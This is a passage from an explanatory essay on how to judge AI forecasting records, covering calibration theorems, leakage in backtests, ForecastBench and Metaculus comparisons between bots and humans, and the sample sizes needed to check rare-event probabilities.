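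$$p_1G(c_1)(a-c_1)+p_2G(c_2)(a-c_2)=p_1G(c_1)(c_2-c_1).$$

The expected product no longer depends on the weather, $a$. On day 101 it is $0.6\times2\times0.1=0.12$ whether it rains or not, and a finer grid would make it smaller. The excesses therefore grow too slowly, compared with the number of days, to cause much miscalibration. A slight variant of the method uses the average error at each value instead of the total excess. Foster and Hart prove that on a grid with steps of $1/N$, this variant's expected calibration error falls to at most $1/(2N)$ in the long run. On this grid that is five percentage points, and no method confined to the grid can guarantee a smaller error.

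Hart proves that $N^3$ forecasts are enough for some strategy that knows nothing about the events to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most $1/N$. The AI that advises the health service has a record of 1,000 forecasts, which would be enough to guarantee an error of at most ten percentage points. Guaranteeing five points would take 8,000 forecasts, and a tenth of a point would take a billion. These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of events, and calibration may be much easier on ordinary ones. Even so, a forecaster who knows nothing could not count on being closely calibrated over 1,000 forecasts.

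Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration may be so common because the method is easy. FiveThirtyEight's election and sports forecasters gave events a 10% chance 107,962 times, and 9% of those events happened. Foster and Hart do not accuse anyone of using their method on purpose, but they think it would be interesting to check whether forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones.

### Why a stricter test does not help

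The problem is much more general than calibration, so making the calibration test harder, for instance by checking separately on weekends, after rainy days, or in every third month, does not solve it. In the standard set-up, a tester called Alice wants to know whether Bob, who says he is an expert, knows anything. She fixes a pass-or-fail test in advance, and Bob knows what it is. The result depends only on the forecasts Bob actually makes and the outcomes that actually occur. (Statisticians call such a test prequential.) Alice also wants the test to be fair, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities must have, say, at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are.

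For any such test, a Bob who knows nothing can choose his forecasts at random in a way that gives him almost the same 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes. According to *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013), Sandroni proved this in 2003 for tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. In 2008 Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests that end at some finite but unbounded time, and Shmaya proved it for infinite sequences.

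The proof for finite tests applies John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem to the test, viewed as a game between Bob and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If Bob knew the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choices, he could report the true probabilities and would probably pass, because the test is fair. So Bob has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy is good against all of them. Hart had used the same argument in 1995 to give a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result.

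There are limits to what Bob can do. The minimax argument proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show how to find it. Computer scientists have designed a test that takes an impractical amount of computation to beat. No single strategy beats every fair test, so Bob has to know which one he faces. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, prove that Alice can't exploit this just by choosing her test at random. If Bob knows the probability that she'll pick each test, he can still pass with high probability on any sequence.

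### Ways out, and what they cost

The theorem has several conditions, and dropping one of them can give Alice a test that works.

She can ask Bob for his whole theory, not just the forecasts he happens to make. *A Nonmanipulable Test* requires him to give, at the start, a probability for the next event after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The test fixes a list of sequences and draws a neighbourhood around each one, small enough that Bob's theory gives all the neighbourhoods together very little probability. It repeats this with smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not on the list but falls inside a neighbourhood every time. A true theory passes with probability one, while every random way of inventing theories fails on some sequences.

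This result is remarkable, but Alice would get little practical use from it. The sequences on which a faker fails form a set that is large in a topological sense, which does not make them likely. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail, and they do not recommend the test. A whole theory is also enormous. For 30 yes-or-no questions in a row, it contains $2^{30}-1$ probabilities, just over a billion. An AI is easier to question about imaginary histories than a human expert is, but asking it that many questions is still impractical.

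Alice can also make assumptions about how the events arise. If she knows that they are independent tosses of one biased coin, she can require Bob to name the same probability every day and compare it with the long-run frequency, which leaves a faker no reliable way to pass. Sandroni and Shmaya extend this to exchangeable processes, in which the order of events carries no information, so the events behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Their test needs an infinite record, and an ignorant Bob can still pass with any finite one. Drug approvals and wars also do not look much like tosses of one coin, so Alice would be relying on an assumption that the record cannot establish.

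A more practical approach is to compare experts with each other. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rank two forecasters by the probability that each gave to everything that happened. Suppose rain is a fair coin toss, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After ten days with five rainy ones, the ratio of these probabilities is

$$\left(\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.1\times0.9}\right)^5\approx135,$$

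so the first forecaster is far ahead. The logarithm of this ratio, 4.9 nats, is just the difference between their total log scores. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that their ranking is essentially the only one that meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that it should not favour the wrong expert when the other has the right model.

They also describe a cross-calibration test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which checks how often events occur for each combination of the experts' forecasts. In the example of rain every second day, the forecaster who says 50% would fail at once, because it always rains on the days when the other forecaster says 100% and never rains on the days when the other says 0%.

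The winner of a comparison may still be a poor forecaster. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads is wrong, but beats a forecaster who is further off. Comparisons also need at least one forecaster who knows something, because two ignorant experts can both pass some comparative tests.

### Contracts that only an expert would sign

Alice can try to offer Bob terms that he will accept only if he knows something. Suppose she pays him 10 for his forecasts and fines him 100 if he fails her test, which rejects a true expert 5% of the time. A true expert expects to gain $10-5=5$. The fine would deter an ignorant Bob if he usually failed, but by the theorem he can pass almost as often as the expert, so he accepts too. Olszewski and Sandroni's unbeatable test would deter him, but only if he judges the contract by its worst possible outcome.

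In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) make each expert's payment depend on a rival's forecasts. Each expert receives a small bonus, plus the difference between the two Brier scores if they did better than the rival, or minus it if they did worse. On average nobody can beat an expert who reports the true probabilities, so that expert expects to earn at least the bonus. An ignorant expert risks facing a rival who knows the true probabilities. This contract works even with a single event, but again it assumes that ignorant experts are extremely cautious. It also fails if two ignorant experts give identical forecasts, since both then collect the bonus. AI forecasters built on the same general model might well give identical forecasts.

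Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define an expert as someone who can find things out. They prove that if experts cannot gather further information, any contract that every expert would accept is also acceptable to every charlatan. This no longer holds when experts can gather more. In their example, there are two possible models of the world, one giving an outcome a 75% chance and the other 25%. The forecaster receives a fee, names the outcome he considers less likely, and pays a fine if it occurs. An expert can first run a pilot study that points to the correct model three times in four.

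Suppose the fee is 45 and the fine is 100. A charlatan who thinks the two models equally likely would expect to pay the fine half the time and lose 5 on average, so he refuses. The pilot study reduces the expert's chance of paying the fine to 37.5%, which leaves an expected profit of 7.5 before the cost of the study. But a charlatan who believes that one outcome has a 60% chance expects to gain 5, so he signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can keep out every charlatan, whatever he believes.

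Contracts like these seem hard to offer to an AI. They work because the forecaster cares about the money and is free to refuse. A developer can reward a model in training for good scores, but the model can't turn the offer down, so the developer doesn't get the information a refusal would have provided.

### What carries over to AI forecasters

The strategies above need feedback, because each forecast corrects for the outcomes of earlier ones. Many AI records don't allow this. In the invented table of ten medical forecasts, which is a separate example from the record of 1,000, the AI made all ten on the same day, before any outcome was known. In that situation, a forecaster who knows nothing can't guarantee a calibration error below 50%. If every event happens, the error is 100% minus the average forecast, and if none happens, the error is the average forecast. These two errors add up to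 100%, so one of them must be at least 50%. To do better, the forecaster would need some information, such as a base rate.

When outcomes arrive steadily, a developer could produce good calibration without intending to deceive anyone. *Calibeating* describes a simple correction that replaces each forecast with the frequency of events on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same value. If it has rained on 40% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this reduces the Brier score by at least the original calibration error and keeps whatever the forecaster knew about which days were different. The correction helps people who use an AI's forecasts, but the calibration of a corrected record is mainly evidence about the correction rather than the AI. The correction also wouldn't work for a drug's ten-year risk, because there would be no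 outcomes to correct with.

None of the theorems show that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed one on a proper score. In Murphy's decomposition, a forecaster can remove calibration error by bookkeeping, but it cannot gain discrimination that way. Suppose rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, so a forecaster who knows this can predict some days with 90% confidence. On those days the expected Brier score is 0.09. A forecaster who groups them with days that have a 50% chance of rain will do worse, however well calibrated the group is.

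If Alice turns the Brier score into a pass-or-fail test by passing everyone who scores below 0.2, the theorem does not apply, because her test is not fair in the sense that the theorem requires. When the events are fair coin tosses, a forecaster who knows this scores about 0.25 and fails. So Alice can keep out ignorant forecasters only by sometimes rejecting a perfect expert in a field where outcomes can't be predicted. That trade-off is good for the health service, which has no use for such an expert.

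In practice, this means asking for skill against a strong reference, because a weak one can make a poor forecaster look good. When rain falls every second day, the forecaster who says 25% and 75% does much better than the base rate, which scores 0.25, but much worse than the rule "the opposite of yesterday", which scores close to 0. A good reference would be the best forecast available without the AI, such as a simple rule or a market price, corrected for calibration so that the AI gets no credit for calibration alone. Where other people's forecasts are public, the reference should combine them. Perdomo and Recht show that the same kind of error correction lets a forecaster with no knowledge of its own do nearly as well as the best adviser it can listen to.

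Calibrated forecasts are useful to a decision maker no matter who makes them or how they came to be calibrated. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who hears a rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecasts are calibrated, she can unpack her umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, or above 20% if she hates getting wet, without first studying the local forecaster's habits. They also describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than it suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and far more accurate model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

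This is a good reason to want calibrated forecasts, but calibration does little to help the health service choose between drugs. If a calibrated adviser gave every new drug the base rate of 3.2%, the health service would refuse them all, including the safe ones.

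## How AI forecasting records are made and what they show

A good score against a strong reference is evidence of foresight only if the forecaster did not already have the answers. The surest way to rule that out is a live test, which records forecasts before the outcomes exist. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six AI models about each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. The models could search the web freely because no page yet contained the score.

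That test took 39 days. A live test of ten-year drug risks would take ten years, and a developer who has just changed a system usually wants to know within a week whether the change helped. Researchers therefore often run backtests, which ask about past events and in which the system is supposed to use only what people knew at an earlier date. A backtest could cover every drug approved in 2010 in one afternoon. But the model, its search engine and the list of questions all come from the present, and any of them can reveal information about the outcome.

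### How backtests leak the future

Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved gives away its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. Early resolution can also give away a yes, since usually only a yes can be confirmed before the deadline. One data set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved by then if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that data set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another.

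Those shares are large enough to matter. Suppose a system would get a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions without the trick but gets 0 by spotting it. If these questions make up 10% of the test, the system's average score improves by 0.02. That equals the gap in October 2025 between GPT-4.5, at 0.101, and superforecasters, at 0.081, on the benchmark ForecastBench, according to the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026). Paleka and colleagues counted questions that allow the trick, which doesn't prove that any model used it. Test designers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions whose every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

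Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can hint at their own answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One data set includes a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that data set right by picking up on shortcuts in the questions.

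Google and other search engines also leak information about later events. They let users limit results by date, but pages change without changing their dates, and an old article may sit beside a sidebar of new headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricting the results to January to September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them, and a filter that removes pages mentioning those events can't easily undo the ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had any reason to look up before the pandemic.

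A model's training data may also contain the outcomes it is asked to predict. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when that data is supposed to end, but they do so to warn users about outdated knowledge, not to certify backtests. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it did not know when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October were already discussing a visit. The only firm limit on the training data is the model's release date, and even after that a developer can add newer facts to the instructions the model receives with every conversation.

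These leaks make it hard to judge claims of superhuman forecasting that come from backtests. Metaculus discusses a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, narrowly better than a human crowd's 0.0952. Without a statistical recalibration that nobody had applied to the crowd, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. Backtests are still useful for development. Several systems whose makers backtested them with strict cutoffs later did well in live tests.

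### Estimating the size of the leak

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, testers suspect that it memorised the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. This happened because a model's training data best describes the world just before its cutoff and becomes more outdated with every month after that.

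If a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without the leak could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score. The leak could therefore have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85, and Zhang and Stadie prove that adding questions from the same backtest does not narrow that range.

They also model what a leak does to a single forecast. Let $P_{\text{honest}}$ be the forecast that the model would have made without it, and let $w$ be how far a half-remembered outcome $Y$ pulls the forecast towards the truth:

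$$P=(1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}}+wY.$$

The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest forecast's error, so the Brier score is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. Suppose an event happened and the honest forecast was 30%, for a score of 0.49. If the remembered outcome gets a weight of $w=0.5$, the forecast becomes 65% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.12.

If the training data covered an event well enough for a model to learn the outcome, the model's score improves most where a forecast made without that knowledge would have been worst. In a backtest on drug safety, a model would therefore gain most from withdrawals that surprised everyone and were widely reported. Those are also the withdrawals that the health service would most want a model to predict in advance.

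To measure a leak, a tester needs something from outside the backtest, such as a firm cutoff date. Forecasting skill should fade gradually across that date, but memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden jump in the model's errors is a sign of leakage. The tester can also use a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's error score is 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.17 to 0.19 on similar questions. Staler knowledge and harder questions then account for 0.02 of the suspect model's increase. The other 0.04 is the estimated leak, so the suspect model's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.18.

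This works only if the clean model's knowledge becomes outdated in the same way as the suspect model's. Zhang and Stadie found an apparent leak of 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model for one of the Qwen models, but no significant leak when they used a better-matched model.

The researchers tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's news-style documents included the outcomes of past questions. Seeing an outcome once improved the leaky copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and seeing it 64 times improved it by 0.063. The leaky copy's errors jumped by 0.052 at the planted cutoff, against 0.012 for the clean copy. However, the true average benefit on the leaked questions was only 0.024. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy had learned to lean towards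 "no", which hurt it on later questions and made the jump look bigger. A jump at the cutoff is therefore a reason to distrust a backtest, but subtracting it is not a reliable way to correct the score.

Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They found no significant leak in five models whose raw scores looked suspicious. But those tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more, and some only those of about 0.10 or more, which is several times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. The methods also assume a model without web search, so they don't help with the Nobel Prize problem.

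### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Live tests are the better evidence for comparing the best AI systems with the best humans, because the gap between them is small. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such test, ForecastBench, which publishes questions in rounds of 500. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The prompt for each market question includes the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, meaning the probability that the platform's traders or forecasters gave the event at that time.

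The institute has tested superforecasters on these questions only once, in July 2024, when 39 took part. The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so a direct comparison of Brier scores would mostly measure whose questions were easier. For market questions, ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting the market's Brier score on the day the forecasts were due, so a forecaster who does exactly as well as the market gets zero. The 57 market questions from the human round that have since resolved were fairly hard. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 on them and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173 (lower is better).

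In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with parity, but also with a modest advantage for either side. On market questions alone, Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters.

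The institute itself cautioned that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that comparing new systems with forecasts from 2024 takes a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, focuses on that extrapolation and objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The company adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts. Using the median of 39 people's forecasts probably recovers some of the advantage of a team, but it can't replace discussion among them.

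The new superforecaster round that the institute planned for autumn 2026 could settle much of this. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, was still citing the July post as his evidence on 19 November.

Good Judgment's newer *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with a prediction market rather than AI. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won it. Sixteen races on a single night are weak evidence, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states.

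### The copier line

The prompt includes the market price, so a forecaster could do well on market questions by copying it. This is a more awkward problem than the age of the human baseline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to calculate how well a forecaster could do by copying.

ForecastBench publishes its scores as a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. If $s$ is a forecaster's adjusted score and $C$ is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions (0.0769 in August 2026), then

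$$\text{Brier Index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{s+C}\right).$$

A forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would have $s=0$ and an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and a little less accurate, so copying it gives an index of 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecaster (market questions, August 2026) | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
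| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute ran its own test models on the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, the models did barely better than answering 50% to every question. Their scores rose by about 16 points when they were given the price, but they would still have done better by submitting it unchanged.

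Dominus then tested 527 entries separately against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. The test uses the due-date price, not the older price in the prompt, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. Some of them may have done as well as that older price. In a simpler comparison that does use the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) scored no better than someone who had copied it.

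The correction matters because in a field of 527, a few entries will look good by luck. Before the correction, two entries stood out. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, chance alone would make about two look this good. Dominus thinks these two results can fairly be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is a good argument in the superforecasters' case, because they were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but a weaker one in Cassi's, because the institute singled it out for already being ahead on many of the same questions.

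The evidence that anyone on ForecastBench can beat the market is suggestive at best. Matching a good market is still an achievement for a forecaster who works without seeing its prices, but nobody can tell from the leaderboard which forecasters do. Some of the 30 highest-ranked entries have forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price up to 67% of the time. This doesn't prove that they copied, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would land close to the market. Dominus also points out that the superforecasters had the market price too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

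Suppose the health service's AI had earned its record of 1,000 forecasts purely by copying market prices. The record could be live, free of leaks and well calibrated, with excellent discrimination, but its accuracy would come entirely from the traders' knowledge. Nobody runs a market on the new treatment, so the AI would have no price to copy, and its past accuracy would be no reason to believe its 0.1% forecast. Using market prices is still reasonable because they contain useful information, and someone who only asks about events with busy markets may not care where the accuracy comes from.

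An AI system can copy human forecasts even when its prompt doesn't include a market price. Paleka and colleagues note that people may have debated a question online for years before a researcher gives it to a model, so their forecasts can be in the model's training data or search results. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. In its explanation of one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". One ForecastBench leaderboard excludes models given the market price, which helps, but a system with web access can often look the price up. For the health service, the most relevant part of a record would be the questions for which no market or public forecast existed.

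### Bots against professionals

Metaculus did more to prevent copying when it compared AI systems, or bots, with its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their records on the platform and their clear explanations. In the spring 2026 tournament, bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus says the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, though a bot could still look for a market on the same event elsewhere. The organisers chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot onto the team. They then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

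Each question's score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, in hundredths of a nat. A negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus published the first four results below, and its analyst Ben Wilson published the last two.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
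| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots assigned the actual outcomes probabilities about 18% lower than the Pros did, on a geometric average. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which is almost no evidence of a difference. The interval in the table, which is derived from that p-value, is still wide enough to include a real advantage of several points for either side. The next section explains why about a hundred questions leave this much uncertainty.

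"Bots" here means the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so someone who picked an AI forecaster at random would probably have done much worse than the Pros. In spring, nine of the ten individual Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four did.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest in which bots and members of the public answer the same questions, though bots cannot win prizes. Metaculus's own bots, which run a standard model with a simple prompt, came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Specialised systems have done better. Preseen's AI came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, treats these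 results with caution and compares them to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten adds that each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use different questions, human opponents and scoring methods. In both, humans clearly led in 2025 and neither side clearly led in 2026, so this parity is unlikely to be an artefact of one benchmark's frozen baseline or market prices. There is much less evidence that AI now beats the best humans.

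### Whether a record survives an update

Each of these records belongs to a whole forecasting system, not to AI in general or to a model such as GPT-5.5. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to assess their reasoning. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several research services in parallel before it forecasts. Such systems do noticeably better than the models they use. In autumn 2025, Metaculus found that the five best beat simpler bots built on the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. Alexander estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. A doctor who asks a chatbot a question therefore can't assume that Cassi's record applies to it, even if Cassi uses the same model.

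Small changes to a forecasting bot can also affect its score. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 twice with the same prompt and news service, once at its standard setting and once with instructions to reason for longer. The longer reasoning raised its average score from 4.6 to 11.3, a larger difference than the gap between first and twelfth place among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself. All seven other models tested this way also did better with more reasoning. Switching search services made no difference distinguishable from noise.

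Updating a model or its prompt usually improves its forecasts, but not always. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and the older GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, both with extra reasoning, although the uncertainty is large enough that GPT-5.2 may be just as good. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the human community's. The tuned prompt did this better than the original, but it averaged 2.8 points in a live tournament of about 350 questions, while the original averaged 4.7.

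Even if a system is frozen, its record becomes a less reliable guide over time because its knowledge goes stale. A live record always describes the system as it was some months earlier. The spring tournament closed to new forecasts in mid-April, but Metaculus didn't publish its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), until 2 September. During the season, developers could switch to newer models or rewrite their prompts, so a single score may cover several different systems. Metaculus's own bots stayed the same throughout, so their records are easier to interpret, though these bots did not perform best.

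An old version's record is still some evidence about a new version's accuracy. To find out how much, a developer can run both versions on the same live questions and compare their probabilities, which gives part of the answer before any question resolves. If the probabilities are nearly the same on hundreds of varied questions, most of the old record probably applies to the new version, at least for questions like those. If they often differ, the new version needs its own record.

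The health service would have to check very small probabilities separately, because two versions could agree closely on ordinary questions while one gives 0.1% where the other gives 1%. Tournament bots may not try to make that distinction. In a survey of bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus found that 38% of the prize winners set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and that winners who did so tended to score higher. A bot with a minimum of 1% cannot forecast 0.1%. If a developer removed the minimum so that the health service could use the bot, its forecasts below 1% would have no track record.

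## How many resolved forecasts are needed, and why rare disasters need most

About a hundred shared questions were too few to show whether Metaculus's best bots or its Pros were ahead in 2026. How many would be enough depends on the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question. Suppose these differences have a true average of $d$ and vary from question to question with a standard deviation of $s$. Over $n$ independent questions, the observed average typically differs from $d$ by about $s/\sqrt n$, its standard error.

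By the usual convention, an observed gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $d=(1.96+0.84)\,s/\sqrt n$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(z_a+z_b)^2\,s^2}{d^2},\qquad z_a=1.96,\quad z_b=0.84.$$

Suppose the differences in Brier score between two forecasters have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one forecaster is truly better by 0.01. Then $n = 7.84\times0.04/0.0001$, or about 3,100 questions. A gap of 0.02, like the one between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, would take about 780. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots trailed the Pros by 1.25 points. The width of the published interval suggests that confirming a true gap of that size would take about 1,700 questions, or seventeen tournaments as large as that one.

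Published figures can be lower. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores AI agents against Polymarket prices. The paper calculates that an agent needs 1,392 forecasts to show an edge of 0.01 over the market and 348 to show an edge of 0.02. It uses a standard deviation of 0.15 rather than 0.2, and a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold because it looks only for agents that beat the market.

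The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 affects the number of questions needed more than the choice of test does. For events near 50%, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the standard deviation equals the distance between the agent's forecast and the market's, so they are assuming that the two typically differ by 15 percentage points. An agent that differs by $g$ and is exactly right gains $g^2$ per question on average. Even an excellent forecaster therefore needs a very long track record to prove that it is better than the market if the two mostly agree. With the two-sided test, it needs about $7.84/g^2$ questions, which is 784 if it differs from the market by 10 points and over 3,100 if it differs by 5.

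### Questions that share a cause

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. If the score differences on any two questions have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their mean is $1+(n-1)r$ times larger than it would be otherwise. The record is then worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent questions. With 500 questions and an average correlation of 0.05, that is about 19. Adding more questions of the same sort barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 20.

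An average correlation of 0.05 across all pairs is high for a varied record, since most pairs of questions have nothing to do with each other. But a record can lose most of its value with much less. Suppose the 500 questions are ten about each of 50 drugs, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions about the same drug and none between drugs. The average over all pairs is then only 0.009, but the record is worth 91 independent questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that several markets on one election would break their assumption of independence, and recommend error estimates that treat such a cluster as a unit. (A forecaster can also exploit a shared cause by betting on it, as the next section explains.)

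### The threshold for a risky decision

Telling two forecasters apart is easy compared with checking a forecast of 0.1%. To see why anyone would need to, suppose an action brings a gain unless a disaster happens, in which case it brings a loss $K$ times as large. If the probability of disaster is $p$, the action pays on average only if $(1-p)>Kp$, which means

$$p<\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the probability has to be below about 0.1%. With $K=500$, the formula gives the health service's threshold of about 0.2%.

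Now suppose an AI has given a very low probability to each of $n$ independent events, and none of them has happened. If such events really happen at a rate $p$, the chance of this clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

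This is the rule of three. 300 clean cases support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Combined with the decision threshold, the rule requires about three times as many clean cases as the ratio of loss to gain. The health service would need 1,500, and a disaster a million times as bad as the gain would require three million.

Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In practice, some cases often do appear. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases anyway, so they also needed comparison groups of patients who had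 not taken the drug.

Accurate probabilities don't guarantee a record free of disasters. If the AI's 0.1% is exactly correct, there is a 22% chance that 1,500 such forecasts will pass without a disaster. One disaster raises the upper limit on the disaster rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. For an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.1% is below 0.2%, the health service would need about 9,700 forecasts and could expect about ten disasters among them.

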